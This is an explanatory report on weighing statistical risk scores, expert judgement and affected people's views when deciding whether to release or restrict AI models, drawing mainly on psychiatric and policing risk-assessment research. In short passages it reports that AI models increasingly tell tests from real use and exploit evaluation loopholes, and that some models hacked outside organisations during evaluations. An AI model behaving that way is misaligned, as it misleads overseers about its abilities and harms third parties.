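# Combining statistical risk scores, expert judgement and the judgement of affected people in decisions to deploy or restrict AI

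## What are the three kinds of judgement, and what decision do they serve?

Deployment decisions are choices about whether to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system available, to whom, and on what conditions. Usually the company that built the system decides. Sometimes a government decides or pressures the company. A hospital or bank that might use the system then makes its own decision. All of them have to act before anyone knows what harm the system will do. They can consult statistical risk scores, experts, and the people the decision would affect, and these sources may disagree.

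Psychiatrists and courts faced this difficulty long before AI, in deciding whether to release patients who might turn violent. Regulators face similar choices about drugs and nuclear plants. Psychiatry is an especially useful comparison because researchers can check years later which patients committed violence. Much of the vocabulary below comes from psychiatry.

### The choices open to a decision-maker

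A developer has options between releasing a model fully and withholding it. Full release means that anyone may use the model. In its most open form, anyone may also download the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and run the model on their own machines. A developer can instead release the model with safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies did so in 2025 after tests could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

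A narrower option is to give only selected users access. OpenAI planned to share GPT-5.6 with only a small group of partners at first, on the Trump administration's recommendation, as McNeal reported in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026). Google made a similar choice for its Gemini 4 Argon model in September 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Limited access can also produce evidence about a model's effects. Partnership on AI (2024), a coalition of companies and civil-society groups, advises developers to try frontier models (the most capable ones) in limited, experimental settings and study the effects before considering full deployment.

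Delay can apply to a model's release or its training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described a training delay of at least six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* added that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Some risk remains during a delay, since a company's own staff and software may still use an unreleased model. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

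After releasing a system, a developer can switch it off temporarily (suspension) or permanently (withdrawal). According to a paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, developers should decide in advance what would trigger either step, who can authorise it, and what customers who depend on the model would use instead.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can control requests and update protections, but it loses most of that control once the weights are public and outsiders run their own copies. The business outlet Inc. Russia explained this in its coverage of a policy that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published in December 2026. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that, under this policy, approval to offer a model through a website or to other programs does not cover publishing the weights. A developer may therefore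 have to make the decision twice for one model. "Restriction" here means any limit on availability, from narrower access to complete withdrawal.

### A score, an expert and the people affected

An insurer sets an eighty-year-old driver's premium with a formula that uses his age, mileage and past claims. The formula produces an actuarial score, which is a risk estimate made by combining measured factors under a fixed rule. The final step involves no discretion, so two clerks who enter the same figures get the same score. Roychowdhury and Adshead point out in *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* (2014) that designers of such tools look for a strong statistical link between the factors and the outcome and do not try to explain it. They also note that an actuarial score estimates how often members of a group with these characteristics have the outcome within a set period. The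 insurer therefore cannot tell from the score whether this particular man will crash.

In expert judgement, a person with relevant training weighs the evidence and reaches a view of the case. For example, a doctor might examine a driver and conclude that he should stop driving at night. The doctor can consider things that a statistical formula leaves out, such as a new medicine that makes the driver drowsy. But expert judgement is also inconsistent. Roychowdhury and Adshead note that the structure of a purely clinical opinion varies from one clinician to the next, and perhaps from one patient to another with the same clinician. In structured professional judgement, the expert rates a set list of evidence-based factors and then decides the overall level of risk without a formula. This is meant to reduce the inconsistency while keeping the flexibility.

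The driver and the parents whose children cross his street are affected parties, meaning people who would bear the harms or lose the benefits of a decision, whether or not they use the system. The driver knows what life without a car would be like. The parents never get into his car, but they have a stake in whether he drives it. With AI, the group may be large and scattered. If DeepSeek stopped publishing its strongest models' weights, for instance, firms that must keep confidential data on their own machines would be among those to lose out.

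Medicine gives the affected person's judgement force by requiring consent. Before a treadmill test of the heart, a patient hears what the test is for, what might go wrong and what would happen after a bad result, and may then refuse. Roychowdhury and Adshead ask why a psychiatric patient should not have the same opportunity before a violence assessment, which can lead to him losing his liberty. They observe that, in practice, professionals are unlikely to give his view as much weight as their own.

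### How likely is the harm, and is that acceptable?

People often argue about these as though they were one question. They call for different kinds of evidence.

Roychowdhury and Adshead cite figures showing that only 13.5% of the people whom an exercise test marks as likely to have a cardiac event go on to have one. Hospitals do not detain these people, and would not do so even if the figure were 90%, because competent adults may take risks with their own hearts. A psychiatric patient whom clinicians rate as dangerous, however, may lose their freedom because of an uncertain forecast. One can defend this difference by arguing that violence harms other people, but that argument is about who bears the harm, and a more accurate forecast would not settle it.

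The two kinds of mistake also harm different people. Roychowdhury and Adshead, following the psychiatrist Anthony Maden, observe that professions and societies treat a missed violent patient as much worse than a needless detention. A missed case is visible and exposes the clinicians to hostile inquiries, whereas a needless detention harms the patient, and nobody can show that the patient would not have been violent if free. An AI developer's incentives are more mixed, since release brings revenue and a public disaster brings scrutiny, but the person who chooses the cut-off will still rarely suffer the consequences of both kinds of error.

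Written procedures can hide the distinction between measuring risk and deciding how much risk is acceptable. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sets out a process in which a developer compares the results of a risk assessment with risk tiers before deciding whether to proceed. Measurement may help place a model in a tier, but setting where each tier begins and what a developer may do in it is a choice about acceptable risk.

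The likelihood of harm also depends partly on the decision. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how people build and govern it, and rejects the view that the chance of disaster is fixed. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the narrower point that likelihood depends partly on the decision seems right. DeepSeek plans to switch off its online protections when it tests models it may release for download, because those filters may not be included with the weights. The same model could therefore pose a modest risk on a company's own servers and a larger one as a download, so a probability of harm is of little use unless we know which release it describes.

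### What an accurate test can and cannot establish

Suppose a company screens 10,000 accounts for people who use its model to run scams, and 1% of the account holders do. That 1% is the base rate, or how often the outcome occurs in the whole group. The company's test has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 80 of the 100 scammers. Its specificity is 90%, so it clears nine in ten honest users and wrongly flags the rest.

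| | Scammers | Honest users | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 flagged accounts, or about 7.5%, belong to scammers. This share is the positive predictive value. It is low because honest users outnumber scammers by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. The result surprises most people at first, because 80% and 90% seem to describe a good test.

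The same result follows from odds. Before the test, the odds that an account belongs to a scammer are 1 to 99. A scammer is eight times as likely as an honest user to trigger the flag (80% against 10%), a figure statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 8 to 99, which is a probability of 8 in 107, or 7.5%. If one account in ten belonged to a scammer, the same test would have a positive predictive value of 47%. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* states that sensitivity and specificity generally stay broadly stable as a condition becomes rarer, while the positive predictive value falls.

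In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) calculated how often warnings from a hypothetical algorithm with a likelihood ratio of 10 would be right. Among people discharged from hospital after self-harm, 16% harm themselves again within a year, so two-thirds of the warnings of further self-harm would be right. Suicide in the general population has a base rate of 0.01%, so one warning in a thousand would be right. They also warn that studies create an artificial base rate of 50% when they assemble equal numbers of people with and without the outcome. In such a sample, the scam test above would have a positive predictive value of 89%.

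A test with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. Roychowdhury and Adshead wrongly describe a tool with a positive predictive value of 50%, in a group where 10% are violent, as no better than tossing a coin. A patient the tool flags is five times as likely to be violent as one picked at random. Likewise, a flagged account in the example is seven and a half times as likely as the average account to belong to a scammer.

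AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a method ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The scam test scores 0.85, counting ties as half, and would do so at any base rate. This makes AUC convenient for comparing methods but a poor guide to how likely a flagged case is to have the outcome. *A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia* reports on a screening tool for patients leaving hospital that had an AUC of 0.67. About 1% of the patients it flagged were convicted of violence within a year, compared with 6 of the 2,359 low scorers, or roughly 0.25%. The tool did separate the groups, but a hospital that detained everyone it flagged would have held about a hundred people for each one convicted that year.

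Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the company tells its staff that a flagged account has a 7.5% chance of belonging to a scammer, and about 75 in every 1,000 flagged accounts do, the estimate is well calibrated. A manager who confuses sensitivity with predictive value and says the chance is 80% is badly calibrated, although the ranking of accounts, and so the AUC, has not changed. Conversely, someone who gives every account the overall 1% chance is perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole but does not help staff tell one account from another.

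If the company locked all 1,070 accounts, it would stop 80 scammers and shut out 990 honest customers. Assuming that locking an account fully prevents the harm, the policy is worthwhile only if missing one scammer is more than about 12 times as bad as locking out one honest customer (990 divided by 80). The 12 comes from the table, but people have to judge how bad each error is, and victims of fraud may well judge this differently from customers who have lost access to their work.

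### Why a benchmark result is not yet a risk score

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which developers compare AI models. A model's score might be the share of hacking exercises it completes. This resembles an actuarial score because a fixed rule, rather than someone's discretion, turns performance into a number. But the number measures ability, not the chance of harm. An insurer can estimate the chance of a crash from age and mileage because it has records of many earlier drivers and their claims. Estimating harm from a hacking benchmark would require a similar record of many past releases, with each model's score and the harm that followed, and no such record exists for frontier models.

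Incident reports are accumulating, but they do not fill the gap. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases from July to September 2026 in which companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations. One case has something like a denominator, because Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and identified three organisations that its models had hacked. Those figures describe one company's tests and do not show how a model's benchmark score relates to how often it causes harm in ordinary use, which a risk score would require.

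Safety benchmarks have this problem too. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety? (2026)*, a review of 210 of them, criticises the habit of treating measures like refusal rates as real-world outcomes. It notes that halving a model's toxicity score need not halve the harm. It recommends estimates that combine the severity of a harm with a calibrated probability. That is the right target, but checking calibration requires data on real-world outcomes, which is missing.

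Test results can mislead even as measures of ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. A strong result on a dangerous task is still good reason for caution, and a weak one is somewhat reassuring if the testers tried hard to draw the ability out. To turn a test result into a probability of harm, someone has to estimate how many people would attempt the misuse, what else they would need, and how often the safeguards would stop them. At present that estimate is expert judgement, even when a benchmark result prompted it.

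## How does structured professional judgement differ from actuarial scoring?

Actuarial and structured professional judgement tools may start from much the same facts about a person, but an actuarial tool uses a formula to reach the final assessment, while structured professional judgement leaves it to an expert. Forensic psychiatrists, who treat mentally ill people who have committed offences, have used both for decades.

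### One patient, two assessments

Martin is an invented patient. At 26 he stabbed his flatmate in an argument about money, after several days of drinking and a month without his antipsychotic medication. He had already broken the terms of a supervised release. A secure hospital has treated him for schizophrenia for three years, and his team must now advise whether to discharge him.

The team could use the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), an actuarial tool with twelve items, nearly all of them about a person's history. To set the points, designers of such tools follow up a sample of past offenders and see how often people with each answer commit new violence. If 30% of the whole sample did so, the designers might add one point for every five percentage points that a group's rate is above 30%, and subtract one for every five percentage points below it. The table applies this rule to five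 items, using invented rates.

| Item | Martin's answer | Violent reoffending among people with this answer | Points |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Failed on an earlier supervised release | Yes | 45% | +3 |
| Under 27 at the time of the offence | Yes | 40% | +2 |
| Serious alcohol problems | Yes | 40% | +2 |
| Never married | Yes | 35% | +1 |
| Schizophrenia | Yes | 15% | −3 |
| Total | | | +5 |

The assessment ends when the assessor looks up the total in a second table, which might show that 42% of people in the original sample with similar scores committed a violent offence within seven years. The minus sign beside schizophrenia follows the real VRAG, which lowers the score for that diagnosis because offenders with schizophrenia in its original sample were less likely to reoffend violently than the other offenders. Because the items describe the past, three years of successful treatment don't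 change Martin's total. Static-99, an actuarial tool for men convicted of sexual offences, also relies mainly on unchanging, or "static", facts.

The team could instead use the HCR-20 (Historical Clinical Risk Management-20), a structured professional judgement tool now in its third version. It lists twenty factors: ten about the person's history, five about his recent mental state and behaviour, and five about the circumstances he will face. The clinician rates each factor as present, partly present or absent, and then rates how relevant it is to this person's violence. Martin has rarely held a job and has stopped taking his medication before, so his clinician rates both factors as present. She rates the missed medication as highly relevant, but unemployment as having little relevance because he was no more aggressive out of work than in it.

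She then writes a formulation, an explanation of why Martin has been violent and might be again. The manual calls this "an individual theory of risk" (quoted in Chevalier, 2017, *The association between structured professional judgment measure total scores and summary risk*). She might write that without medication Martin comes to believe the people he lives with are stealing from him, that drink makes him quicker to act on the belief, and that a shared flat keeps him close to the people he suspects.

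The clinician uses the formulation to imagine scenarios in which Martin becomes violent. In one, he moves into a hostel, misses two injections and attacks another resident. In another, he lives alone and attacks the brother who looks after his money. She then identifies precautions for each scenario, such as a flat of his own, a nurse who gives the injections, and someone other than his brother to manage the money. Finally, she gives a summary risk rating of low, moderate or high. She rates Martin's risk as moderate and explains in her report that this assumes the precautions are in place.

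The HCR-20 has no table of rates, so nobody can read a percentage off it. Researchers often turn the ratings into numbers, scoring each factor 0, 1 or 2 and adding the scores for a total between 0 and 40. This lets them test the same clinician's ratings with and without her final judgement. Chevalier complains that some studies report only the total, and so test the tool without the judgement that clinicians are supposed to add.

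### What each side claims

The case for adding up item scores goes back to Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who compared clinicians' forecasts with those of formulas in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). The argument that grew out of his work is that a formula gives a factor the same weight in every case, while a clinician may give a drinking problem more weight on Monday than on Thursday, perhaps because of the last patient she saw or a vivid detail in the file. If she knows something useful that the formula leaves out, the designers can add it as another item.

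Robyn Dawes took this further in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). By an "improper" model he meant a sum whose weights nobody has optimised, such as one that puts every factor on a common scale and counts them all equally. Dawes argued that even these sums often predict better than experts. In his view, experts know which factors matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but are bad at combining them. The exact weights make little difference when the factors tend to rise together, because someone who scores high on most of them will rank near the top under almost any positive weights. On this view, Martin's clinician should rate the twenty factors and add them up, without adjusting the total afterwards.

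Stephen Hart and Kevin Douglas, who both helped to write the third version of the HCR-20, are among the leading defenders of structured professional judgement. They also supervised Guy's (2008) doctoral thesis, *Performance Indicators of the Structured Professional Judgment Approach for Assessing Risk*, which sets out the complaints that actuarial tools can leave out relevant factors, may not work in new populations, and give little help in managing or preventing violence. A sum also hides cases in which one factor outweighs all the others. For example, a man with a steady job, no drinking problem and a stated plan to kill his former wife might have a low total.

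If clinicians can tell which factors matter for a particular person, their summary ratings should predict violence better than a plain sum of the same factors.

The claim that structured judgement helps prevent violence is harder to test. The 42% figure doesn't help Martin's team reduce his risk, since he cannot change his age at the offence, whereas the formulation identifies his medication, drinking and housing as things they can work on. If the team acts on it and Martin harms nobody, a study of accuracy will count any warning about him as a false alarm. Such studies cannot show whether structured judgement prevents violence, and they may score a clinician as wrong when the plan worked.

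Structured professional judgement can be used for a new hazard, such as misuse of an AI model, because experts can list the relevant factors without the record of past outcomes that actuarial scoring requires. But the evidence that it works comes from a field with such records, where research had already suggested which factors to list.

### Which method predicts violence better?

Structured professional judgement and actuarial scoring both do better than unaided opinion. Chevalier cites a 2000 review by William Grove and colleagues as finding that mechanical methods generally outperform unstructured clinical judgement. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2024) is a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 31 studies that directly compared tools with unstructured judgement, covering 45,673 risk judgements. Total scores on the tools predicted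 violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgements did, and the advantage held after the researchers allowed for weaknesses in the studies. Because the result concerns total scores, it supports rating a set list of factors and adding up the ratings, but it does not show whether a clinician's summary rating improves on the total.

Guy found that unstructured judgement had an AUC of 0.58, compared with 0.68 for structured professional judgement tools and 0.67 for actuarial tools. The figure for unstructured judgement comes from only six samples, totalling 699 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.65. The true gap between unstructured judgement and the two kinds of tool could therefore be much smaller or larger.

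Actuarial scoring and structured professional judgement predict about equally well. In ten samples, researchers had assessed the same 1,031 people with an actuarial tool and with summary risk ratings. Guy found AUCs of 0.63 for the actuarial tools and 0.65 for the ratings. In 44 samples that allowed a comparison between actuarial tools and the total scores of structured professional judgement tools, the results were virtually identical. Guy's thesis did not clearly favour structured professional judgement, although two people who had written such tools supervised it.

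Sexual offending may be an exception. Chevalier describes a 2009 meta-analysis by Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon, who measured the gap between the scores of reoffenders and other offenders in standard deviations. The gap was 0.67 for actuarial tools and 0.66 for the total score of a structured tool, but only 0.46 for the summary ratings that clinicians made with that tool. This is a fall in AUC from about 0.68 to about 0.63. The clinicians seem to have rated the factors well but lost accuracy when they combined them into a summary rating, as Dawes would have predicted.

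Chevalier tested that final step more widely. She gathered 69 samples, with 10,871 people, in which researchers had recorded both the total score and the summary rating from the same structured tool. The average AUC was 0.70 for each. The two differed significantly in only eight samples, and she would have expected about four such differences by chance. The rating did better in five of the eight and the total in three. So clinicians ranked people about as well as a plain sum did. This result is better for the clinicians than it seems, because a three-level rating produces many ties, which usually lower an AUC.

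She then asked whether the summary rating adds anything once the total is known. Only 23 of the samples, with 3,684 people, had the necessary figures. Among people with the same total, each step up in the rating, from low to moderate or from moderate to high, multiplied the odds of the outcome by 1.96 (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 2.51). If a patient with a given total and a moderate rating has a 20% chance of violence, or odds of 1 to 4, a patient with the same total and a high rating would have a chance of about 33%. Among people with the same rating, each extra point on the total raised the odds by about 9%, so one step in the rating raised the odds about as much as eight points on the total.

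This is compatible with ratings and totals being about equally accurate, because two equally accurate forecasters can make different mistakes, and someone who uses both will then do better than someone who relies on one. Chevalier's result suggests that clinicians notice things the total leaves out, and that using the total corrects some of their mistakes. The result is less secure than the finding that the two are about equally accurate, since the rating made a significant contribution in only 11 of the 23 samples, and the size of that contribution varied between samples by more than chance would explain. Selective publication does not seem to account for the result, because the figures Chevalier took from published reports did not differ significantly from those she obtained by writing to researchers.

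This gives some support to Hart and Douglas, since a strict follower of Dawes would have expected the final judgement to add only noise. But Hart and Douglas's argument about relevance suggests that ratings should outperform totals, and on average they did not.

### Who carried out the studies?

The designers of risk tools can earn money from manuals, training and expert testimony, and many also publish studies of how well their tools work. Researchers tested whether designers' own studies reported better results, using 104 samples covering nine common tools, including the VRAG, Static-99 and HCR-20. They measured performance with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool flags someone who reoffends divided by the odds that it flags someone who does not. A useless tool has a ratio of 1. The ratio was 6.2 in studies that a tool's designer had co-written and 3.1 in independent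 studies. Designers or translators had co-written 25 of the studies, and none of the 25 disclosed the interest.

Designers may get better results for innocent reasons, such as training their raters more carefully or testing a tool on the kind of people they built it for. They may also leave disappointing results unpublished. The evidence for the effect is rather thin, because designers contributed only 12 of the 104 samples, and the difference was no longer clear when the researchers grouped moderate-risk people with the low-risk group instead of the high-risk one. Chevalier's review found no significant effect of authorship on the AUCs. Even so, a hospital choosing a tool has good reason to prefer independent results.

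Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, pooled only independent tests with at least 100 patients. All the patients had left secure psychiatric hospitals, as Martin hopes to. For violent reoffending, the second version of the HCR-20 and the VRAG each had an AUC of 0.69, while Static-99 had 0.64. Structured professional judgement and actuarial scoring therefore still perform about equally when the designers' own studies are excluded.

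In the same review, the ten historical factors of the HCR-20, used alone, had an AUC of 0.72, slightly above the figure for all twenty. That result comes from only three studies and the confidence intervals overlap, so it doesn't show that the other ten factors make forecasts worse. But there is no sign that they improve the ranking either. They may be useful for planning, since a team can change where Martin lives but not his criminal record.

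Too few studies of the third version of the HCR-20 qualified for Ogonah and colleagues to pool, so most of what researchers know about the tool's accuracy comes from the earlier version. In the two samples in Chevalier's review that used the third version, the summary rating ranked people slightly less well than the total score (0.75 against 0.76, and 0.73 against 0.77), but it significantly improved prediction when combined with the total.

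### How often is a warning right?

A team deciding about discharge cannot tell from a tool's AUC how many of the people the tool flags will be violent. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, pooled 73 samples of nearly 25,000 people in total, covering both actuarial and structured professional judgement tools. For tools that predict violence, the median positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who went on to be violent, was 41%. The median negative predictive value, the share of people not flagged who did not go on to be violent, was 91%.

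In a typical sample, then, 59 of every 100 people flagged would not be violent during the follow-up, and 9 of every 100 people cleared would be. Fazel and colleagues calculated that a hospital would have to detain a median of two flagged people to prevent one from being violent, and could discharge a median of ten cleared people before one was violent.

About 24% of people across all the samples went on to offend, so clearing everyone would have been right about 76% of the time. This makes the 91% less impressive than it looks. The 41% also depends on the base rate, and it ranged from 27% to 60% across the middle half of the samples.

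Unlike structured judgement, actuarial tools give a percentage, which is useful only if it is well calibrated. Of the 50 studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed, only one reported calibration, and this was among the main reasons they rated 49 of the 50 at high risk of bias. A hospital that tells Martin his risk is 42% is therefore relying mostly on the tool's original sample, which may have come from another country and another decade.

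Martin's moderate rating avoids this problem only because it includes no number. One clinician may use "moderate" for a 10% chance of violence and another for 40%, and neither will find out that they disagree. Ogonah and colleagues conclude that good tools can support clinical decisions, but that hospitals should not use them to decide how long to keep someone unless studies have shown that the tools have high sensitivity.

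### What happened when police officers used a checklist?

Most of the research above involved psychiatric patients or prisoners, and clinicians or trained students often did the rating. British police forces have used structured professional judgement in much more hurried conditions. Since 2009 most have relied on the Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Honour Based Violence (DASH) checklist. An officer who attends an incident asks the victim 27 questions, such as whether the abuse is getting worse and whether the abuser has a criminal history. The officer then grades the risk of serious harm as standard, medium or high. Guidance suggests a high grade for 14 or more "yes" answers but leaves the decision to the officer. A high grade can lead to a meeting where several agencies plan how to protect the victim.

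Turner, Medina and Brown (2019), in *Dashing Hopes?*, examined 41,570 incidents between partners or former partners in one large city force. They took one incident for each couple, with no other recorded in the previous two years, and checked what happened to the victim over the following year. They defined serious harm as a criminal charge for a violent or sexual offence at least as severe as assault with injury. By this definition, 5.6% of the victims were seriously harmed.

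| Officer's grade | Cases followed by serious harm | Cases not followed by serious harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | 67.2% | 76.7% |
| Medium | 27.0% | 19.7% |
| High | 5.7% | 3.5% |

Officers graded only 5.7% of the cases that led to serious harm as high, and two-thirds as standard. Their AUC was 0.544, barely better than guessing. These figures imply that about 9% of the victims whom officers graded high went on to suffer serious harm, compared with 5.6% of victims overall. An officer who graded every case standard would have made fewer errors but identified nobody for protection, so the overall share of correct grades is a poor measure of performance when the outcome is rare.

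Turner and colleagues then fed the same answers into a logistic regression, a formula that weights each answer to estimate the probability of harm. On cases not used to fit it, its AUC was 0.596, which is still poor. As Meehl would have expected, the formula predicted better than the officers' grades for every definition of repeat partner abuse that the researchers tried. Some of the gap may also come from the officers' use of only three grades, with about three-quarters of cases in one of them, whereas the formula could give almost every case its own probability.

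The officers and the formula relied on different answers. The officers' grades were most closely related to the victim's fear and her report that the abuse was getting worse. The formula kept 12 of the 27 questions and dropped both questions about fear, though this does not settle how well victims can forecast harm. The formula's strongest predictors included the abuser's criminal history and a recent pregnancy or birth. The officers had useful information but gave it too little weight, which may be the pattern Dawes described. But no single question predicted serious harm well. None of seven other machine-learning methods, some much more complex, did meaningfully better than the regression.

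Turner and colleagues accept that officers may look less accurate than they are because police action prevented some of the harm they foresaw, but doubt that this changes much. If a high grade brings effective protection, a correct warning will look like a false alarm. Martin's successful treatment would create the same problem for a study of the HCR-20. But officers graded only 3.7% of cases high, so protection for those victims cannot explain why officers missed 94% of the cases that did end in serious harm. When the researchers accounted for whether police had charged the abuser or dealt with him in some other way, the AUC rose only from 0.544 to 0.545.

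### Why might research and field results differ?

DASH is an extreme case, but these tools tend to be less accurate when ordinary staff use them in their daily work. In Chevalier's review, the average AUC in research studies was 0.71 for both total scores and summary ratings. In field studies it was 0.65 for total scores and 0.66 for summary ratings. She suggests that research projects often use specially trained raters with postgraduate degrees, while raters in the field may be police officers or nurses.

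A fault in the final judgement should have lowered the summary ratings but not the totals. Both fell by about the same amount, so the more likely cause is something they share, such as poor information about the person or careless rating of the factors. Replacing the clinician's last step with a formula would not fix that.

The police data show that recorded information can be wrong or missing. Turner and colleagues compared victims' answers about the abuser's criminal history with the force's own records. The abuser had a record in 52% of cases where the form listed no criminal history, and in 76% of cases where it listed the history as "not known". Officers could have checked the records, and official policy required them to. In a further 19% of incidents, which the researchers left out of the analysis, all 27 answers were "not known".

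The setting makes this less surprising. An officer arrives during or soon after an assault and asks a frightened stranger about strangulation and sexual abuse, whereas Martin's clinician has had three years and a thick file. Turner and colleagues report early signs that some officers predicted better than others, and that these officers had also obtained more informative answers. They may have been better at talking to victims.

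The outcomes are unreliable too, because police records contain only the harm that someone reported and that led to a charge. A victim whose partner controls her money and movements may never call the police again. The data would then show no further harm, and the officer who graded her as high risk would appear to have been wrong. Researchers who follow patients after discharge have a similar problem. Of the 50 studies in Ogonah and colleagues' review, 47 measured new offences or convictions, and only three asked patients or people who knew them about violence.

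Published accuracy figures may also be too high. In Chevalier's review, AUCs fell by 0.02 for totals and 0.03 for ratings with every additional 100 people in a sample, possibly because small studies are more likely to be published when their results are striking. Accuracy also varied by country. The average AUC was 0.59 in the United States and nearly 0.80 in the Netherlands, though these averages come from only eight and nine samples respectively. The difference could be due to training, record-keeping or the kinds of people assessed, but it is not possible to tell from the review how much each contributed.

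The police study is therefore weak evidence against structured professional judgement in general. It tested one checklist, which officers completed quickly and often wrongly, and a formula given the same answers did only a little better. It is stronger evidence that a method can lose accuracy when an organisation gives it to different people with less time. Turner and colleagues recommend that forces check criminal records every time they use DASH, and their preliminary analysis suggests that more accurate criminal histories would significantly improve a statistical forecast. They also cite Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who found that a formula using only age and criminal history performed nearly as well as COMPAS, a commercial criminal justice risk tool with 136 inputs.

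## What happens when experts may override a score?

Many organisations that use an actuarial score let staff change the result. Martin's hospital, for instance, might score him with the VRAG and then allow his psychiatrist to move him to a higher or lower risk level. Unlike in structured professional judgement, the score determines his risk level unless someone finds a reason to depart from it.

### The broken leg

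Paul Meehl, whose work began the case for formulas, also supplied the best-known argument for overriding them. He imagined a sociologist whose equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. The professor's doctor then mentions that his patient has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would lower the estimate, but the equation does not account for broken legs because too few people in the data had one.

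Risk assessment also has "broken leg" cases, in which a fact the score leaves out should change the prediction. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) mentions a person who has a high score but is physically incapacitated. Similarly, if a stroke paralysed Martin, he would still have five points on the VRAG.

The example is persuasive because the doctor is certain of the fact and the fact almost settles the outcome. A psychiatrist's sense that Martin is hiding something is much weaker evidence. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned that clinicians left to themselves find too many exceptions, and so make more wrong changes than right ones. Researchers can test this wherever an agency has kept both the original and changed scores.

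### Do overrides improve the forecast?

Prison and probation services have the most data. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (*Psychology, Public Policy, and Law*, 2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools. Some of the studies reported separate results for people whose risk level staff had changed. For these people, the original levels had an AUC of 0.674 (95% confidence interval 0.638 to 0.711) and the changed levels had an AUC of 0.593 (0.540 to 0.646).

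Both figures describe the same kind of people, so the fall does not mean that staff simply picked cases that were hard to predict. But the comparison only measures how well the levels rank overridden people against one another. Suppose officers move 200 people to the highest level and 120 of them reoffend, when the score implied that 40 would. The officers were right to worry about this group, but everyone in it now has the same level, so the AUC within the group is 0.5. A better test is whether overridden people reoffend more often than people with the same original score whom staff did not override.

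The American federal probation service has enough data for something close to that test. Its officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which scores 15 factors and sorts people into four risk levels. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) checked whether 259,571 people under supervision were arrested again within two years. Officers had changed the level for 10.6% of them, and about 99% of the changes were upward. The table covers only the 27,480 people with a changed level.

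| Risk level | Rearrested, grouped by the tool's level | Rearrested, grouped by the officer's level |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Low/moderate | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Moderate | 27.9% | 16.9% |
| High | 18.2% (33 people) | 16.9% |

The tool's levels separated these people fairly well, except for the very small group it rated high. The officers' levels did not separate moderate from high at all, and the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

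The facts that led officers to raise someone's level also seem to have been little help in predicting reoffending. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier study of 58,524 assessments from the same service, in which people whose levels officers had overridden reoffended at similar rates to others with the same original level. Among people the tool rated moderate, their own regression results also imply a rearrest rate of about 29% for comparable people whom officers left at that level, against 27.9% for those whom officers moved to another.

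Closer supervision might have prevented some of the crimes that officers expected. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% whether people were grouped by their original risk levels or by the levels after overrides. This argument fails because both rates count the same people and the same arrests, so they had to be equal. Closer supervision may instead have uncovered more offences, and the study does not show which happened.

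Some of these overrides followed a blanket policy rather than case-by-case judgement. The policy let officers raise the risk level of anyone convicted of a sexual offence, and it accounted for 45% of the overrides. Officers put 93% of these people in the highest level, and the AUC among them fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Overrides at an officer's own discretion also lowered the AUC, but by less, from 0.67 to 0.63.

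Officers had to explain their discretionary overrides in writing. More than half of the reasons concerned things the PCRA already measures, such as drug problems or criminal history, so officers were counting the same facts twice. Others concerned workload. People under location monitoring take up more of an officer's time, but that does not make them more likely to commit a crime. *Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2023), a study of 15,744 offenders in Quebec, also concluded that overrides stem from a perceived mismatch between predicting risk and managing it.

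Results elsewhere are similar. In Orton and colleagues' study of 40,539 people in Ontario, staff changed the risk level in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those changes were upward. The changed levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. Palo Alto University's *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism* reports that committees in Minnesota changed the risk level of roughly half the sex offenders leaving prison in 2012, and that accuracy fell there too. But that study is small, with only 26 of its 650 people rearrested for a sexual offence.

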